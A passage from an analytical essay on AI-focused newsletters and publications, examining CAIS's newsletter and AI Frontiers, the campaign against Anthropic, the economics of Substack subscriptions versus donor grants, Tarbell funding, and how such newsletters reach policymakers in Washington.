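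The writers disclosed in their first sentence that CAIS had published the paper. But they quoted no critics of it, although their report on the Pope's encyclical on AI in the same issue included several critics, some of whom said the encyclical dodged hard questions. One obvious objection to the paper is that a country that believes its rivals are about to deploy AI weapons may deploy its own despite the risk of betrayal. An independent editor would probably have asked the writers to include someone making that objection.

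However, the newsletter offers general readers a lot for free. Its writers work among researchers and can explain a long technical report in a few paragraphs. They are also fairly open about their opinions. In 2025 they recommended *AI 2027*, a scenario about how superintelligence might arrive, but said they disagreed with parts of it and thought deterrence could matter more. A reader who knows about *Superintelligence Strategy* can see where that disagreement comes from.

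### AI Frontiers

CAIS's other publication, AI Frontiers, prints essays by outside experts. It began in April 2025, and anyone may submit an article. At launch, it offered experts a way to reach researchers and policymakers without relying on "noisy social media channels" or spending years building a following (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Its writers disagree on some questions. In the first batch, Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the US and China have a shared interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. Jason Hausenloy, a staff writer, wanted to stop selling certain chips to China because America would otherwise lose its lead. They have disagreed more sharply in 2026 over the moral status of AI. Heather Alexander argued that American states were banning AI personhood too early, and the philosopher Jeff Sebo set out ways in which an AI could matter morally, but Hendrycks warned that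 utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

The range of views is narrower on whether AI is worth worrying about. Going by their titles and summaries, none of the 13 newest essays in late November 2026 argued that people exaggerate AI's importance or dangers. The editors may be turning such essays down, but it is at least as likely that sceptics don't submit them to a site run by the Center for AI Safety.

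According to its About page, AI Frontiers receives support from CAIS and selects submissions for important ideas and accessible writing. The page does not mention a firewall or name CAIS's donors. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief, and Hiscott is a core contributor. Transformer's firewall separates its newsroom from the staff of Coefficient Giving, but a firewall at AI Frontiers would have to separate two roles held by one person, because Hendrycks also directs its funder, CAIS.

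AI Frontiers therefore mixes the two kinds of editing. Its authors speak for themselves and can contradict CAIS, but an advocate chooses which contradictions to publish. This makes its independence hard to judge. On 19 November 2026, for example, it published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), which argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Publishing the essay looks brave because effective altruists supply much of the money in this field, but it also fitted with what the editor-in-chief had recently written about utilitarians. An essay defending Anthropic would have been a better test of independence that week, because CAIS had just attacked the company.

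### Reporting on a fight with Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and was racing to build AI that improves itself, despite having warned that such AI could escape human control. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Hendrycks also signed, as did Wesley Holliday, a senior editor at AI Frontiers.

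According to *‘Not a safe AI company’*, an article by Constantin (2026) for the technology site The Next Web, CAIS made three charges against Anthropic. It said the company was presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, had in February dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anyone can check the second charge against Anthropic's published policy. Whether the three together make the company unsafe is a matter of judgement, and CAIS had taken a side.

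CAIS gave two accounts of its role in the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), it said it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Constantin reported that CAIS had organised the statement, and the statement's website lists CAIS contact addresses. Six days later, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) told subscribers that the statement "was led by CAIS". The newsletter's readers therefore got a franker account than journalists who relied on the press release.

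That is proper disclosure, and it came as soon as the writers named the statement. But the headline and introduction came first, and neither identified who was accusing Anthropic. The wording also favoured the accusers. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the statement "highlighted" Anthropic's risk-taking and "points out" something about the company, which presents the claims as true. Constantin, who had no part in the dispute, used "accuses" and "alleges". A reader could learn from the newsletter that CAIS was a party to the dispute and still take its charges as fact.

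The publisher's stake probably predates the statement. On 10 November, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered a debate among AI safety advocates. Some wanted to persuade companies to stop making AI more capable, while others wanted the most responsible companies to stay in the lead. Eight days later, CAIS led a public attack on the company that presents itself as the responsible one. Gathering so many eminent signatures takes time, so CAIS was probably already working on the statement when its newsletter covered the debate.

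A subscriber could also mistake CAIS's publications for independent sources. Within a week, CAIS put out a press release against Anthropic, an essay in AI Frontiers against effective altruism's ties to AI companies, and a newsletter issue reporting the accusations. Williams may have written his essay without knowing about the press release, but readers should not count the essay and the newsletter as two independent confirmations, because Hendrycks oversees both publications.

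The episode is good evidence that CAIS was not seeking money from Anthropic's employees, who have promised to give away billions. An organisation that wanted their donations would hardly have attacked their employer just before its listing. Publications other than in-house newsletters can have a conflict here too. The chair and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement, and the Institute has given money to the Tarbell Center, so Transformer would have had a conflict to disclose if it reported on the Institute's part in the campaign. That tie is much weaker, though, because Hashim and his reporters did not write the accusation.

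### Newsletters for policy specialists

Risto Uuk writes the EU AI Act Newsletter for the Future of Life Institute. It covers developments in the law and analysis of it, and the Center for AI Safety recommends it to its own subscribers. Many readers of a newsletter about one law will have the text at hand, so they would soon notice if the Institute's views distorted the facts. They would find it harder to notice bias in his choice of which amendments to cover or whose analysis to recommend.

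*policy.ai*, a monthly newsletter on AI and security policy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reads less like a campaign. Alex Friedland writes it, and the ten most recent summaries are mostly about chip exports, defence contracts, budgets and court cases. Only one mentions a proposal to oversee AI risk. As a research centre, CSET has less need to win a particular policy fight than a lobbying group does, although its researchers may still prefer some policies to others. The newsletter may have stopped, since in July 2026 the newest issue on its page seemed to date from the previous autumn.

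AI Policy Weekly has stopped publishing. Its publisher, the Center for AI Policy, was an advocacy group that wanted stronger management of catastrophic risk. Each week the group picked three developments for people who worked on AI policy in the United States. In issue 77, in 2025, it announced that it was closing after two years because it had run out of funding. Reletter's directory listing, *AI Policy Weekly*, also includes a 78th issue from the following month, the last one listed, which said that the group had "paused operations" and recommended another newsletter.

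Naming a newsletter's publisher discloses less than it seems to if the publisher's donors are anonymous. Readers of AI Policy Weekly knew that the Center for AI Policy published it, but mostly not who paid for it. The center said it relied mainly on individual donors, several of whom had made their money at hedge funds or in the dot-com boom, and it kept their names private. It did disclose seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn.

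The closure also shows that an in-house newsletter can fail for reasons unrelated to its readers. A weekly email costs far less than a lobbying organisation, and someone might have paid to keep just the email going. But every issue was free, so the newsletter had no subscription income when the donations ran out. If it had charged Interconnects' price and the same share of its subscribers had paid, AI Policy Weekly would have needed a mailing list of more than 50,000 to raise $100,000, enough for perhaps one writer.

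## How reader-funded AI newsletters earn their money

AI Policy Weekly stopped because its publisher ran out of donations. A newsletter that lives on subscriptions can't lose its income that way, but it needs a great many people to decide that it is worth paying for, and then to keep paying. A simple formula gives what the writer earns:

Yearly income = total subscribers × conversion rate × yearly price × share left after fees

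Total subscribers means everyone on the mailing list, including people who read for free. The conversion rate is the share of them who pay. The price should be the average amount paying subscribers are charged, which may be less than the advertised price if there are discounts. *Substack's 10% Fee Penalizes Success*, from the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that spending on Substack was roughly $450 million a year in mid-2025, spread over 5 million paid subscriptions, or about $90 a year each.

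Publishing on Substack costs nothing until readers pay. In August, Ruzuku (2026), a company that hosts online courses, listed the fees from Substack's own page. Substack keeps 10% of each payment. Stripe, which processes the cards, takes 2.9% plus 30 cents, and a further 0.7% on renewals. When a reader renews for $100 a year, the writer pays $13.90 in fees and keeps $86.10. Fees take a larger share of a $10 monthly renewal, about 16.6%, because Stripe charges the 30 cents every month. Apple takes 15% to 30% if the reader subscribes inside Substack's iPhone app.

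The conversion rate varies much more than the fees do. Substack suggests that 5% to 10% of free subscribers typically pay, according to Newsletter Circle's *Look what I've found about paid subscription*, but many writers report less. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, left The Verge in 2020 to start Platformer, a newsletter on technology companies and society. He brought a list of 24,000 people, some of whom had read him for three years, and thought it would be a "slam dunk" that 10% would pay. The figure was closer to 5%, he said in a passage that the blogger Michael Tsai quoted.

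Figures from other newsletters suggest that getting 4% or 5% of readers to pay is a good result. Technically, which explains software to people who don't write it, had around 2,000 paying readers among its 49,000 subscribers in April 2023, or about 4%, according to Sacra's *Substack Fee Scales With Success*. The Free Press, a politics and culture publication, converted 11.3% of its readers to paid subscriptions in 2025, but Sacra's *The Free Press outperforms freemium models* treats that as exceptional. Among AI newsletters with publicly available figures, the share is much lower, at about 1.3% for Interconnects and under 1% for Understanding AI.

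### What it would take to replace a grant

Asterisk's May 2024 grant was $1,134,769. A newsletter that charged $100 a year and lost 13% to fees would need about 13,000 paying subscribers to bring in as much. If 5% of its mailing list paid, the list would need about 260,000 people. The table instead uses current fees and the prices and conversion rates of real newsletters. It assumes that every paying subscriber renews once a year, on the web and at full price.

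| Assumptions taken from | Yearly price | Left after fees | Share who pay | Payers needed | List needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The round example, with current fees | $100 | $86.10 | 5% | 13,200 | 264,000 |
| Technically (2023) | $80 | $68.82 | 4.1% | 16,500 | 404,000 |
| Interconnects (2026) | $150 | $129.30 | 1.3% | 8,800 | 675,000 |
| Understanding AI (2026) | $79 | $67.96 | Under 1% | 16,700 | Over 1.67 million |

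Interconnects would need nearly ten times as many paying subscribers as it has. Understanding AI has one of the longest subscriber lists in the field, but its list would still need to be more than four times as long.

The comparison is a little unfair to subscriptions, because the grant may have been meant to last longer than a year. If Asterisk spread it over two years, the figures in the last two columns would halve. Interconnects would still need about 340,000 subscribers, nearly five times as many as it had in June 2026, the month its 1.3% conversion rate comes from.

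The number of paying subscribers is also a better guide to income than the total number of subscribers. Conversion rates tend to fall when a list grows through Substack's recommendations, because many of the new subscribers ticked a box while signing up for something else. A writer whose list doubles this way may earn hardly any more. In Sacra's *Justin Gage, founder of Technically, on how Substack earns its 10% take*, Gage said that recommendations substantially increased his number of free subscribers.

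Reader-funded newsletters also have to replace paying readers who cancel. Platformer (2024) reported that its churn, the rate at which paying readers cancel, fell from 4.19% in 2023 to 2.7% a year later. Newton didn't say what period these rates cover, but publishers usually measure churn by the month. If the 2.7% is monthly, a newsletter with 13,000 paying readers would need about 350 new ones every month to keep that number steady, whereas Asterisk's editor has to persuade one funder every year or so.

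### How five newsletters pay their writers

Stratechery is closest to the purely reader-funded model. Ben Thompson publishes some articles free to advertise the regular updates he keeps for subscribers, who supply nearly all his income. Subscriptions are $150 a year, so he could make a very good living from a few thousand readers, and he has been building his readership for more than a decade.

Nathan Lambert charges the same price for Interconnects, according to an old listing, and has about 900 paying subscribers. If all of them paid the full yearly price on Substack, he would keep roughly $116,000 a year. That would be much less than an AI researcher can earn, and the newsletter's costs use up nearly all of it, so he lives on other work, such as advising AI companies. Part of the newsletter's value to him is its effect on his reputation, which the formula leaves out. The same is true of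 writers who earn speaking fees.

Understanding AI has many more readers but a lower price, and Timothy B. Lee has ruled out consulting. If it had 250,000 subscribers in the summer of 2026 and 0.8% of them paid, it would have kept about $136,000 a year, enough for one experienced reporter in Washington but not two. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a newsletter with that many subscribers could still need advertisements.

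Platformer has tried more combinations than the others, and Newton has published some of the results. In 2022 he still described the lack of advertisements as one of Platformer's attractions. He later began selling a single advertisement in the free weekly edition, which brought in nearly $100,000 in its first year, about as much as 800 readers paying $10 a month would bring in before fees. By September 2025, Platformer had thousands of paying subscribers and 200,000 free ones, and had sold all its advertising space through the end of the year. Newton said readers had funded five jobs since the launch, including a part-time assistant's.

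In January 2024 Newton moved Platformer from Substack to Ghost, which charges for hosting instead of taking a share of revenue. Molly White, who writes about technology, calculated that for a newsletter with 7,000 paying subscribers, Substack's cut came to $3,500 a month, while the alternatives she compared cost between $290 and $800.

But Newton's accounts suggest that leaving Substack also had drawbacks. He reported that revenue had grown about 11% in the year of the move, partly because he no longer paid Substack. A writer who stops paying a 10% fee keeps 11% more of the same income. Platformer had saved the fee for only about eight months, but it had also started selling advertisements, so the amount readers paid may hardly have grown. Fewer people were paying $10 to try it for a month. Newton's leading theory was that Substack already has many readers' card details, while his own readers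 now had to enter theirs. He also put off hiring another reporter.

The fifth newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase, has no paywall. Paying readers get little that isn't free to everyone, so their subscriptions are closer to donations. This suits Mowshowitz, who wants his long weekly summaries of AI news to spread widely, because anyone can link to them. But he can't use the usual method of cutting an article off halfway and asking readers to pay for the rest.

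Voluntary payment also makes it harder to distinguish readers from donors. Substack lets writers offer a tier for readers who want to pay more than the standard price. A newsletter with 1,500 subscribers paying $50 each would clearly be reader-funded. But if one rich reader paid $80,000 for a subscription and everyone else paid $70,000 in total, the newsletter would be donor-funded by the definition used here. It would be impossible to tell which kind of newsletter it was from a list of subscribers alone.

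### What paying readers reward

Newton's experience suggests that subscriptions can reward reporting, although critics often assume that they reward opinion more. He wrote in Platformer in 2025 that revenue "correlates fairly closely with scoops", and he blamed his slower growth on having had fewer of them that year. His audience had doubled during Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, when he was getting many stories from inside the company. In *What I learned in my second year on Substack*, Newton (2022) wished that every reporter could get a raise on the day they published something valuable.

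This is the best evidence available on what earns a technology newsletter money, because Newton can compare his stories with his accounts. But it is one writer's impression, and he published no figures on individual stories. People would have looked for news about Twitter during the takeover whatever he had written. He also conceded that a hot take is still easier to sell than a report on a city council meeting. A scoop about a famous billionaire is likely to bring in subscribers, but a careful report on a dull committee is not, even though both take original reporting.

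A fixed publishing schedule also leaves less time for reporting. Newton wrote three times a week, and he said in 2025 that even having coffee with sources was hard to fit in. He thought Platformer would be better if he sometimes took a day off to report, but worried that readers would think he was shirking. They told him to go ahead, saying they were paying for quality rather than quantity. Platformer dropped its fixed schedule in April 2026, though Newton found the change "somewhat terrifying".

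So the pressure to publish often came at least partly from what he imagined his readers wanted. The reassurance he got is weak evidence, however, because readers who send kind replies are the least likely to cancel. Newsletter Circle's analysis of 75,000 newsletters found that 57% of the free ones were inactive, compared with 24% of the paid ones, which gives some indirect support to the idea that payment keeps writers working. Part of that gap must come from selection, since people who never meant to write for long are unlikely to set up payments.

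AI is changing what readers will pay for. In the same April post, Newton said that an automated briefing he had built found stories about as well as he did, and that he expected executives and policy staff to start relying on chatbots for news analysis too. He dropped Platformer's long list of links to focus on original reporting. If he is right about chatbots, writers who mainly summarise AI news will find it harder to charge, and those who break stories will face less competition. It is too early to tell whether his change of focus has worked.

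A recognisable voice also helps. Newton says the newsletter economy is organised around stars, not the ordinary reporters who do much of journalism's original work. Sacra attributes The Free Press's high conversion rate partly to readers who come back for a specific editorial voice. It is hard to know how much voice matters by itself, because the well-known writers started with an audience. Newton had 24,000 subscribers on his first day, and a new writer with the same style and no mailing list would have earned almost nothing.

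Fame also depends on companies that a writer may have to cover. In *What I learned from a year on Substack*, Newton (2021) said he was "like 85% serious" that a Substack grows only through tweets. He later left both X and Substack on principle and admitted that leaving had slowed his growth. A social network or newsletter platform can still cut off most of a reader-funded writer's new readers, even though the writer has no donor to please.

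### Who pays, and whether they change the writing

The price of a $150-a-year newsletter matters much less to an investor, or to an engineer whose employer pays, than to a curious student. That should push writers towards subjects that are useful at work, such as which company is ahead or how to train a model cheaply. Some writers' accounts fit this. Newton wrote that Platformer had long served executives, policy professionals and communications staff. Gage said that a large part of IBM had signed up for Technically after an IBM sales leader recommended it in a speech.

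Still, none of the five AI newsletters has published a breakdown of its paying readers by occupation. Paying readers may differ from free ones, and a list of impressive subscribers also serves as advertising. In *About Platformer*, Newton says the newsletter's subscribers include executives at Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple, but it is not clear whether they pay. If they do, some of Platformer's customers run the companies it investigates, although each pays so little that losing one would hardly matter.

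Audience capture is the incentive people worry about most, but there is less evidence for it than for the others. The clearest case of readers influencing a writer concerns a business decision, Newton's move away from Substack. When he learned that there were Nazi newsletters on the platform, his readers pressed him to investigate. After he published his findings, they overwhelmingly encouraged him to leave. Hundreds of people bought yearly subscriptions when he announced the move.

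Newton clearly agreed with his readers about leaving Substack and has said he is proud of the decision, though it looks like audience capture. He also talked to several prominent Substack writers, who together earned millions of dollars and whose readers were asking them to leave too. Almost none did. They bet that the controversy would pass, and Newton thinks they were right. Readers can therefore push hard for something and not get it, at least when giving in would be expensive.

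Max Read, who writes about internet culture, offers one example of how a writer can resist the pressure to write only what does well. In *Four years of Read Max on Substack*, he lists among his favourite posts of the year several that were not wildly successful, because readers liked them and they didn't make him "want to die". He still gained 809 paying subscribers and about $45,000 in revenue that year. He clearly knew which posts had done well and could afford to write some of the others, though a writer who needed the money more might have chosen differently.

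The readers a writer hears from may not be the ones who provide most of the revenue. Newton said that technology executives and employees had never felt safe posting comments or talking in Platformer's online chat group. If he moved towards the opinions he saw there, he would be following a minority who felt free to speak. Asterisk's editor, by contrast, knows whose opinion decides the next grant.

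Nobody seems to have measured audience capture in AI newsletters. Substack writers can see which articles bring in paying readers, but they rarely publish those figures.

### How the two kinds of money mix

Newton has also become one of the main recipients of donor money for AI journalism. In October 2026 Tarbell opened its $10 million fund to newsrooms, media ventures and series. Its first grant, of $480,000, went to Machine Gods, a podcast by Newton and Kevin Roose, formerly of the New York Times. The two previously hosted Hard Fork. NPR (2026) said the new show would run twice a week, with video, and reach its member radio stations in early 2027. Tani reported that Tarbell gave another $250,000 to an NPR team that covers AI, politics and money.

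The fund is a big change for Tarbell. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, puts its earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000. The Washington Examiner counted 16 Tarbell fellows in 2025 alone, so that figure must leave out fellows' salaries. Still, the grant to Machine Gods is larger than all those earlier grants combined. New grants will mostly run from $50,000 to $500,000, and a few projects could get millions.

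*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that newsrooms can apply for the grants until 11 December 2026 and keep control of all editorial decisions. Tarbell's priorities include investigations of frontier AI companies and their lobbying, as well as coverage of AI incidents, AI policy in the US, UK and EU, developments in China, and effects on jobs. It also wants coverage of AI's "transformative potential".

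Those priorities give applicants a reason to propose some projects over others. An editor with two good ideas, one for a team on AI lobbying and one for a team on AI in schools, can see which is more likely to win $300,000. Tarbell could therefore change what the newsroom covers while keeping every promise about editorial independence. But the priorities are broad, and many would appeal to editors who have no interest in catastrophic risk. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said the fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives.

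The grant pays for a separate show that is free to watch and hear. Platformer still sells subscriptions and advertisements, so the grant doesn't make it donor-funded. But the grant is large for a newsletter. Platformer would need 4,000 readers paying its price of $10 a month to bring in $480,000 in a year, before any fees. It is reasonable to ask whether someone who depends on Tarbell's opinion of a podcast for that much money would write freely about Tarbell or Coefficient Giving in a newsletter.

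Roose answered part of this by saying that Newton had already worked with Tarbell through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions. His account is useful because he and Newton would lose a lot of credibility if it proved false. But it is a grantee's account of its funder, and it can't cover articles that Newton never thought of writing.

The earlier work was a fellowship that Ella Markianos began at Platformer in September 2025 with Tarbell's support, which Newton disclosed when he introduced her to readers. Her first article was about why it is getting harder to understand how language models reason. AI safety researchers care a great deal about this subject, but it is also important for any AI newsletter, so we can infer little about the fellowship's influence from one article. Markianos later covered other subjects, including Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI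 and her attempt to replace herself with a bot.

Understanding AI took on Kai Williams in the same way, and Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* now lists Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital, among its partner newsrooms. Tarbell will pay fellows in the 2027–28 programme between $75,000 and $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. This makes the arrangement attractive to a small newsletter. At Understanding AI's price, a newsletter needs about 1,100 paying readers to cover a $75,000 salary, and with fewer than 1% of subscribers paying, that requires a mailing list of more than 110,000 people.

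Tarbell also supports individual writers. Its residencies can pay for what it calls "entrepreneurial projects", and Transformer grew out of one. A stipend to Jasmine Sun, who writes on Substack about AI and Silicon Valley, later caused a public dispute. A writer like Sun may have hundreds of readers paying small amounts and one large donor, and readers who see only the "subscribe" button would naturally assume that she depends on subscribers.

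Larger publications also combine donor funding with subscriptions. The Argument, a centre-left magazine that sells subscriptions, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. Such funding can help a publication survive until it has enough subscribers. Whether it later becomes reader-funded depends on how many readers pay and whether it has hired more staff than subscriptions can support.

Mixed funding helps editors because a newsletter with subscribers, a few advertisers and a donor-paid reporter can keep going if it loses any one of them. Donors can also pay for slow reporting that readers value but wouldn't subscribe for. But when funding is mixed, readers learn little from a single label for the whole publication, such as "reader-funded". To judge a Platformer article, they would want to know who paid its author, who sponsored that day's edition and whether the subject has ties to either.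 They may also want to know that Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton discloses this at the top of columns about AI, and it is unrelated to Platformer's funding.

Platformer, Understanding AI and Transformer have different editors, prices and readers, but all three have had reporters paid by Tarbell, which is funded mostly by Coefficient Giving. For Platformer and Understanding AI, the tie is small and temporary. A fellow's placement lasts nine months, with the possibility of another year, and then the editor has to find the salary elsewhere or let the reporter go.

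## Who in government reads them

Transformer aims to reach people who make decisions about AI, but none of these publications seems to have published a count of its readers in government. A publisher could get a rough count in a few minutes by searching its mailing list for addresses ending in .gov, though this would miss the many officials who sign up with a personal address.

### What publishers report about their audiences

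Hashim (2026) wrote in *We're hiring a Head of Audience* that Transformer had grown since its relaunch, "with a particular expansion in DC", but gave no figure for Washington. Washington also has many lobbyists, journalists and think tank researchers, who probably subscribe to AI newsletters more readily than officials do. The latest public total seems to be April's 11,000.

The AI Safety Newsletter, with a list about twice as long, gives no breakdown by occupation either. The EU AI Act Newsletter has a longer list still, with over 50,000 subscribers according to *Risto Uuk*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of its author. *Estonian* (Jones, 2024), a page of the Institute's website about the law, called the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers". Policymakers can't make up most of the list, though many may well use it. The European Commission employs about 32,000 people,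 and very few of them work on AI. Uuk helped to shape the Act's rules on general-purpose AI and sits on a board that advises Estonia's government, so some officials who know his views probably heard them from him in person.

The boldest claims come from ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology that carries advertising and accepts donations only if they come without conditions. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, Schneider tells potential advertisers that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it, including staff in the White House and Congress. He also says that it has over a hundred subscribers at the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. This suggests he can count subscribers by employer, but he gives no such count for any part of government. The officials he quotes by name include Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security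 adviser, who said "I like it", and H.R. McMaster, who held the same post under President Trump and listens to the podcast on his exercise bike. These quotes are good evidence that the two men follow ChinaTalk, but they don't show how widely it is read in government.

The reader-funded AI newsletters publish no better data on how many officials read them. Some have far more subscribers, but a long list can contain very few officials. If 4% of Transformer's 11,000 subscribers were officials who work on AI, and half of them read a typical issue, it would have 220 such readers. If 0.1% of Understanding AI's 390,000 subscribers were such officials, and half of them read a typical issue, it would have 195. The real percentages, which nobody outside the two publications knows, matter more than the total number of subscribers.

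Subscribing to a newsletter also doesn't mean that an official reads it. Pew Research Center's *Email newsletters as a source of news* (2026) found that most Americans who get news from newsletters don't read most of the ones they receive. Pew surveyed 5,153 adults from the general public in August 2025, so the result may not hold for officials, though people with fuller inboxes seem unlikely to read more of what they receive.

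Subscriber counts are also a poor measure of influence in Washington. According to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025), the newsletter had 65,000 subscribers, while the Council on Foreign Relations, the Atlantic Council and Brookings had around 200,000 each after two decades of collecting addresses. Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI now has nearly twice as many as any of the three, but few people would conclude that he has twice as much influence on American policy as Brookings.

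### What surveys of Washington found

Several firms survey people in Washington about what they read, but mostly about news in general. Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff across Congress, the administration and the agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. Axios did not report how Penta found its respondents or whether it asked them about newsletters.

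Avoq (2026) did ask about newsletters, using a panel of Washington "policy insiders" run by the polling firm Quadrant Strategies. Avoq describes the people it studies as policymakers, advocates and political professionals, so some of them try to influence officials but are not officials themselves. The announcement gives no sample size. Republicans read newsletters significantly more than other news sources, Democrats favoured news sites, and those Avoq classed as MAGA relied heavily on X and search. Democrats were more likely to follow opinion leaders through newsletters and traditional articles, while Republicans tended to follow personalities on social media.

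Newsletters are a reasonable way to reach Republicans in Washington, but the ones they read may cover Congress rather than AI. Politico Playbook, Politico Influence and Punchbowl News AM ranked highest in an earlier survey described in PR Daily's *By the Numbers*. No newsletter about AI appears in any of the published results. A story in Transformer could well reach more officials through a single link in Playbook than through Transformer's own mailing list.

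Daily newsletter reading may also be declining. In the survey that PR Daily described, it fell from about 75% to 65% in a year. Capitol Communicator's *New survey shows significant decline* (2024) reported that Avoq's respondents were using newsletters, news sites, search, X, Facebook and cable news less on a daily basis, while their daily use of LinkedIn, Instagram and podcasts had grown.

Penta and Avoq both sell communications advice. Avoq's announcement quotes one of its partners saying that reaching policymakers takes a blend of targeted communications, digital amplification and government relations, all of which Avoq sells. Firms like these have a reason to publicise findings that make Washington look complicated and fast-changing. But they also use the research to advise paying clients, which gives them a reason to get it right. The finding that AI use is growing, at least, has some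 support from outside the communications business. Makridis, a researcher at Gallup, wrote that federal and state workers had rapidly taken up AI tools over two years.

### How an article reaches an official

Donor money clearly helps with access. Transformer and the AI Safety Newsletter are free. A government office could easily afford $150 a year for Stratechery, and offices in Washington pay far more for services such as Politico Pro. But one person has to request the subscription and another has to approve it. A junior aide who needs one article for a briefing that afternoon will probably look for a free one. Reader-funded writers can make their policy articles free, and many do, but each free article gives readers less reason to subscribe.

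Free articles are also easy to pass on. *The unseen acceleration* (2025), Transformer's last weekly briefing of that year, calls sharing the newsletter's "single best source" of growth. If an aide forwards each briefing to five colleagues, all five may read it without being on the subscriber list. The list can therefore understate readership in government as well as exaggerate it.

Donor and reader funding differ most clearly in paid promotion. Transformer offered a US candidate between $92,000 and $128,000 a year to lead its audience work. If that person met Transformer's target by adding 9,000 subscribers in a year, the salary alone would be $10 to $14 per new subscriber, before advertising. Interconnects earns about $1.70 a year after fees per subscriber, including those who pay nothing, so it would need about six years to recover $10. Transformer can spend the money because its funder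 wants readers and doesn't need them to pay.

Transformer advertises on LinkedIn, which is a sensible place to look for officials. About half of Avoq's insiders check it, Avoq calls it common ground between the parties, and advertisers there can choose an audience by employer and job title. Hashim hasn't said whom the campaigns target. People who sign up after seeing an advertisement may also be less likely to read the newsletter than those who heard about it from a colleague.

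The public affairs firm DCI and the polling firm Victory Phones surveyed 400 people from a list of more than 20,000 influential people in Washington. Beecher Local's *Washington insiders* (2026) reports that 53% of them said social media had passed traditional media in influence, though few trusted it. Beecher Local gives a margin of error of 4.85 points, so the true share could be slightly under half.

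An official who scrolls past an article on LinkedIn may see only the headline, so whoever writes it has a good deal of power. At Transformer, the head of audience works with reporters and editors on "headlines, framing, and packaging". Transformer's firewall doesn't prevent staff from framing stories to attract the readers the funder wants to reach, though doing so may be perfectly good journalism. A writer who depends on subscriptions is instead tempted to post the most intriguing part of an argument for free and charge for the rest.

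AI tools are becoming another way for this work to reach policymakers. Axios reported that 42% of the policymakers in Penta's survey used AI for background research, their most common use of it. A chatbot can draw more easily on a free article than on one behind a paywall, which gives donor-funded work an advantage here too. But a summary can leave out both the publication's name and the sentence disclosing that Coefficient Giving funds it, so the official may never learn where the information came from. A donor who cares mainly about what officials know might not mind, but a writer who needs subscribers would. AI tools probably matter more as a route into Republican offices, since 69% of Republican policymakers used AI daily and 5% avoided it altogether in their work, compared with 57% and 13% of Democrats.

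These publications also reach officials through other journalists. If a Wall Street Journal reporter picks up an idea from ChinaTalk and an official reads it in the Journal, ChinaTalk has influenced someone who may never have heard of it. Neither a subscriber list nor a survey of officials would show this influence.

### Citations in official documents

A citation is firmer evidence, because it shows that someone used a particular piece of work. In April 2025 the leaders of the House committee on competition with China published a report accusing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of spying and of getting around American export controls. The committee took its estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry and runs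 a newsletter with paying subscribers. The committee said in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) that it was demanding answers from Nvidia about the chips.

The estimate was clearly useful to the committee. It probably didn't change anyone's mind, since the members were already investigating Chinese technology and would have had questions for Nvidia anyway.

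A year later the same committee heard from Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by allies of President Trump. The first footnote in Mahmood (2026) cites Epoch AI for the finding that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, the AI safety community's biggest donor. A witness from the Trump-aligned right was therefore willing to use work that this donor had helped to fund, at least for a statistic.

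SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI had each estimated something that officials wanted to know and couldn't easily find out. A publication that explains or reports the news is less likely to be cited. A congressional aide might first learn about chip smuggling from Transformer, follow its link to a government document and cite only the document. No known congressional letter or report cites Transformer or Asterisk, but nobody seems to have searched thoroughly. Understanding AI and Platformer could also influence officials without being cited.

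Officials' public comments also show what they have noticed. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, had jokingly proposed the writer Andy Masley as the AI industry's most valuable player of the month. Masley had disputed a journalist's figures on how much water AI uses, and she had just corrected them. Krishnan knew about Masley's work, but he also had good reason to like it, because the administration wanted more data centres and the old figures were an argument against them.

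### Dean Ball's route into the White House

Dean Ball got a job shaping national AI policy when his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, had only a few thousand subscribers. He started it in January 2024, the day after he was rejected for a job in AI policy. He wrote in *One Down, Many To Go* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) that it had begun with 40 subscribers and had well over 3,200 by that December. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, and became the main author of the AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July.

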